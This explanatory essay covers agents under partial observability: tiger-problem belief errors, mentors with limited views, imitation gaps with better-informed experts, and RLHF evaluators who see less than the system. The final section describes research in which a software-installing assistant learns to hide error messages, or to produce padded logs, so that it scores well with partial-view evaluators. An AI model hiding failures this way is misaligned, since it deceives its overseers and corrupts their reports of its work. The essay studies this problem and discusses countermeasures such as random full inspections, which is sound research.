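An agent can misjudge risk if its model of its own hearing is wrong. Suppose it assumes that it hears correctly 85% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. After two agreeing sounds, it puts the risk of opening the other door at 3%, but the risk is really 22%, and opening the door loses 14.7 on average. The agent could discover this error by counting how often two sounds disagree, because they would disagree 46% of the time rather than the expected 26%. If someone had instead swapped its left and right microphones, the sounds would disagree as often as expected, so the count would not reveal that the agent was confident in the wrong door.

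The model also has to describe how actions change the world. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that language-model agents often commit to a guess too early because they work from a growing text log and keep no explicit probabilities. Two logs that support the same belief can then lead to different actions. They instead use a separate program to calculate the belief and show the language model only the result. This improved the agents' rewards and made their decisions more consistent in both the tiger problem and a simulated hacking task.

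The program needs a correct model of the task. An earlier version of its algorithm accidentally left out the step that predicts how an action changes the state. In the tiger problem, an agent with this fault that opened a door after two agreeing sounds would still be 97% sure where the tiger was, although the tiger had just moved to a random door. It would expect to gain 6.7 by opening the same door again, but the true expected value would be −45.

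Looking again must also be safe. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. Suppose listening has a 1% chance each time of waking the tiger, which then attacks. If all the sounds agree, the total risk of listening and then opening a door is 5.0% with two sounds, 3.5% with three and 4.0% with four. From the fourth sound on, listening adds more risk than it removes. The storeroom robot has the same problem if it checks a bottle by tilting it slightly to feel whether liquid moves inside.

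Finally, the calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose echoes in 15% of rooms make every sound seem to come from the wrong side, and hearing is perfect in all other rooms. Ten agreeing sounds are no better than one, and the risk stays at 15%. An agent that treats them as independent would estimate the risk at about 1 in 34 million. In such cases, a different kind of sensor can reduce uncertainty more than any number of repeated observations.

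### A mentor with the same view

When looking again adds nothing, the agent can ask a mentor, but how much this helps depends on what the mentor can see. In *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), small language models advised an agent searching for a goal in a 19-by-19 grid. The agent could see only a 7-by-7 area at a time, and it asked for advice whenever it was uncertain about its next action.

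When the adviser received only the agent's current view and proposed action, it almost never suggested a different action. The agent reached the goal in 54% to 55% of 100 test episodes, compared with 53% without advice. When the adviser also received a map of the squares seen so far and a list of past positions and actions, the success rate rose to 70%. The extra information all came from the agent's own past, so the adviser mainly made up for the agent's lack of memory. The agent must also detect when it needs help. Monteiro and colleagues point out that if someone moves a door, the agent's view may still look familiar, and it may confidently follow its old policy and fail.

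Memory doesn't help an agent tell what is inside an opaque bottle. Suppose 999 in 1,000 bottles are empty and the rest hold acid. A mentor who sees only the outside tilts every bottle, because each is very likely to be empty. If every round brings a new bottle, the mentor's chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without pouring acid is 0.999^10,000, or 0.0045%. An agent that copies the mentor has the same chance, so it has no regret relative to the mentor, even though catastrophe is almost certain for both.

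Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial when the mentor is likely to fail. They recommend using a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that without one, it may be better to avoid the application. But it can be hard to tell whether a mentor is safe enough. The mentor described here, for example, would have a 90% chance of completing a 100-round trial without an accident.

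### A mentor who sees more

A mentor who can see inside the bottles would tilt the empty ones and set the full ones down. This advice is much better, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the local generalization inequality requires a single mentor action for each image. Comparing the payoffs of the mentor's two actions directly would not save the inequality. When the bottle is full, those payoffs differ by 1 while the distance between the images is 0, so no L would be large enough.

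The algorithm also fails. Once the mentor has answered "tilt", the algorithm's distance check allows every later tilt, because all the images are identical. The part that learns from the mentor's answers cannot prevent this, because no policy that depends only on the image can match a mentor who sees the contents.

Plaut and colleagues point out in their follow-up paper that earlier guarantees for agents with mentors assumed a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one. This requires the agent to recognise a state it has seen before. The robot could ask about the image of an opaque bottle a thousand times and still not know what the next bottle contains, because bottles with different contents can look the same.

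If there is no safe default, the agent must ask almost every time. Suppose one of two actions is safe in 999 of 1,000 rounds and catastrophic in the remaining one, while the other action is catastrophic in the 999 and safe in the remaining one. Chance decides each round independently, and no observation gives a clue. The best an agent can do without asking is to take the usual action. If it makes 100 queries in 10,000 rounds and the mentor's answers are always right, it acts alone in 9,900 rounds, so

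P(catastrophe) = 1 − 0.999^9,900 ≈ 99.995%

To keep this probability below 1%, the agent could act without asking in at most 10 rounds and would have to ask in the other 9,990. The limit of 10 depends on how common the danger is and how much risk is acceptable, but not on the length of the run, so in a million rounds the agent would have to ask 999,990 times. This rules out a guarantee that the agent can ask less and less often while its risk goes to 0.

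Changing any of these conditions can make the mentor far more useful. If setting a bottle down is always safe, the robot can ask about 100 bottles, tilt those that are empty, and set the other 9,900 down without any risk. It then tilts about one bottle per question. If every bottle of acid has a wet cap, and only 1% of all bottles do, the robot can handle all 10,000 bottles safely with about 100 questions. If the robot uses the same bottle all day, one answer covers every later round, as long as nobody swaps or refills the bottle.

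### Copying someone who knows more

Many agents do not ask during operation and instead learn in advance by copying an expert. If the expert has information that the agent lacks, the agent may learn something that the expert would never do. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. They prove that, with ordinary imitation training, a student that can represent any policy over its observations learns

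student's policy at o = average of the expert's policies over the states that produce o

where the average weights each state by how often it occurs in training. An expert who sees inside the 1,000 bottles tilts 999 of them. The student therefore learns to tilt with a probability of 99.9% whenever it sees this image, including when the bottle holds acid.

Their main example has several doors. The first needs a code, which never changes, and has a reward of 1 behind it. Of the other doors, which need no code, one gives a reward of 2 and the rest are poisoned and cost 2. The good door changes at random from one episode to the next. The expert knows which door is good and opens it immediately. The student sees the expert open each of the unlocked doors equally often, so it learns to pick one at random. With N doors in total, its expected reward is

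−2 · (N − 3)/(N − 1)

With four doors, the student picks a poisoned one two times out of three, and its expected reward is −0.67. The student would earn 1 by entering the code, but the expert never shows it how. The expert's record contains no poisoned doors, so the student cannot learn about the danger from it.

A student that learns by copying an expert won't learn to look if the expert never needs to. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) applies this to the tiger problem. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens, so a student that copies it opens a door at random. With the original rewards, the expert earns 10 per door and the student loses 45 on average.

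Copying an expert can also keep the student from learning how much each outcome is worth. In another of their examples, the agent can't listen, and opening the correct door earns 2 if it is on the left but only 1 if it is on the right. The expert opens each door equally often, so the student does the same and earns 0.75 on average. Always choosing left would earn 1 on average, but the expert's actions don't show how large the rewards are.

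These examples are deliberately simple, but Weihs and colleagues also measured the effect with trained networks. In a task where agents searched the corners of a grid for a goal, students became nearly optimal when they copied an expert with the same range of vision, but did much worse when the expert could see only slightly farther than they could.

The same problem occurs when a language model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher) that has extra information, such as the correct answer. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered from 77% of failed attempts when it had the correct answer and 37% when it did not. The student does not have the answer, so it can at best match the teacher's average behaviour. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews experiments in which such information reduced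 the scores of reasoning models by up to 17% but helped models trained to follow instructions.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from a perfect teacher. In its example, the task is to write a series of all zeros or all ones. A student that picks each digit at random succeeds about once in 524,000 attempts if the series has 20 digits. The teacher is given one random digit in advance and repeats it, so it always succeeds. The student doesn't know that digit, so to the student the teacher's next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already chooses digits that way, so the training changes nothing.

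### Closing the imitation gap

To find where the student can copy the expert, Weihs and colleagues train a second network to predict the expert's action from the student's observations. Where its predictions are good, the student learns mainly by imitation, and elsewhere it learns mainly from rewards. On the poisoned doors, this method reached the best possible average reward of 1. Pure imitation reached −0.59, and learning only from rewards reached 0 because the agent never found the code.

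This would work less well in the storeroom. The second network would predict "tilt" with 99.9% probability and be right for 999 of 1,000 bottles, so the student would mostly keep copying. For the bottle of acid, where the prediction fails, the student would have to learn from the result of its own action, which is safe in a simulator but not with real acid.

Li and colleagues instead restrict the teacher by training it alongside the student and repeatedly pulling its policy back towards what the student can copy. The teacher can then no longer rely on knowing where the tiger is, so listening becomes useful. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the student improves as it would with ordinary learning from rewards. This method needs trial and error, so it too depends on a simulator that includes the hidden danger.

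A student can learn by copying a better-informed expert if it can eventually work out what the expert knows. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) analyses this case under the condition that, roughly, the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares copying with learning from rewards without the expert's information, using simulated walking tasks. Copying takes less computation, but it can fail in ways that the slower method avoids. The 2024 paper's condition does not hold for the opaque bottle, and the expert's knowledge is useful there only if the agent can still ask for it when it acts.

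### Evaluators who see less than the system

So far the mentor has known at least as much as the agent, but in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models, the people giving feedback often know less than the system. They compare pairs of examples of the system's behavior, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to score well according to that model. If people see only part of what happened, they reward what looks good to them.

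Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove what this leads to under the following assumptions. The system sees the full state. The evaluator sees only observations, which the state determines without noise, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator usually chooses the example with the higher expected value under that belief, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Training uses unlimited comparisons but relies on the false assumption that the evaluator saw the full state.

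Training then maximises the value that the evaluator assigns to the system's behaviour, which may differ from its true value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the system's behaviour, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

judged value − true value = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not have the highest judged value. Replacing the best policy with the selected one raises the judged value and lowers the true value. The left side of the equation therefore rises, so E⁺ must rise, E⁻ must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in E⁺ *deceptive inflation* and the fall in E⁻ *overjustification*. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

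One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The installation succeeds half the time (an illustrative number), and the assistant decides beforehand whether to hide errors.

| What happens | True value | What the evaluator sees | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Failure, error shown | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Failure, error hidden | −2 | No message | −0.5 |

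When no message appears, the evaluator believes there is a 75% chance that the assistant did not attempt the installation, which has value 0, and a 25% chance that it hid a failure, which has value −2. The judged value is therefore 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5. If the assistant shows errors, its average true value and judged value are both 2.5. If it hides them, its true value falls to 2 but its judged value rises to 2.75, so the assistant learns in training to hide them.

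If the evaluator believed that a missing message meant a hidden failure more than half of the time, hiding errors would no longer benefit the assistant. But suspicion can cause overjustification. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator assumes that a missing message means the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would prefer not to read.

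Lang and colleagues show that training can sometimes correct for the evaluator's limited view if the evaluator's belief is known. In four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, the corrected version found the best policy in three of them. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was compatible with several sets of values, some of which favoured hiding errors. In such cases, even unlimited feedback cannot determine which set is correct. Where the feedback does determine the values, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the result, but real beliefs are hard to specify and differ from person to person.

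They also mention combining easy partial observations with more laborious full ones. Suppose evaluators fully inspect a share q of the assistant's runs, and training averages all the scores. A hidden failure then scores −2q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, which is worse than the −1 for an open failure when q is above one third.

If a hidden failure had a true value of −100, and the evaluator thought there was a 0.5% chance that it had caused a missing message, the judged value would still be −0.5. Inspecting slightly more than one run in 200 would be enough, because each discovery would lower the average score far more. In both cases, the inspection must reveal what happened, and the assistant must not be able to tell which runs evaluators will inspect.
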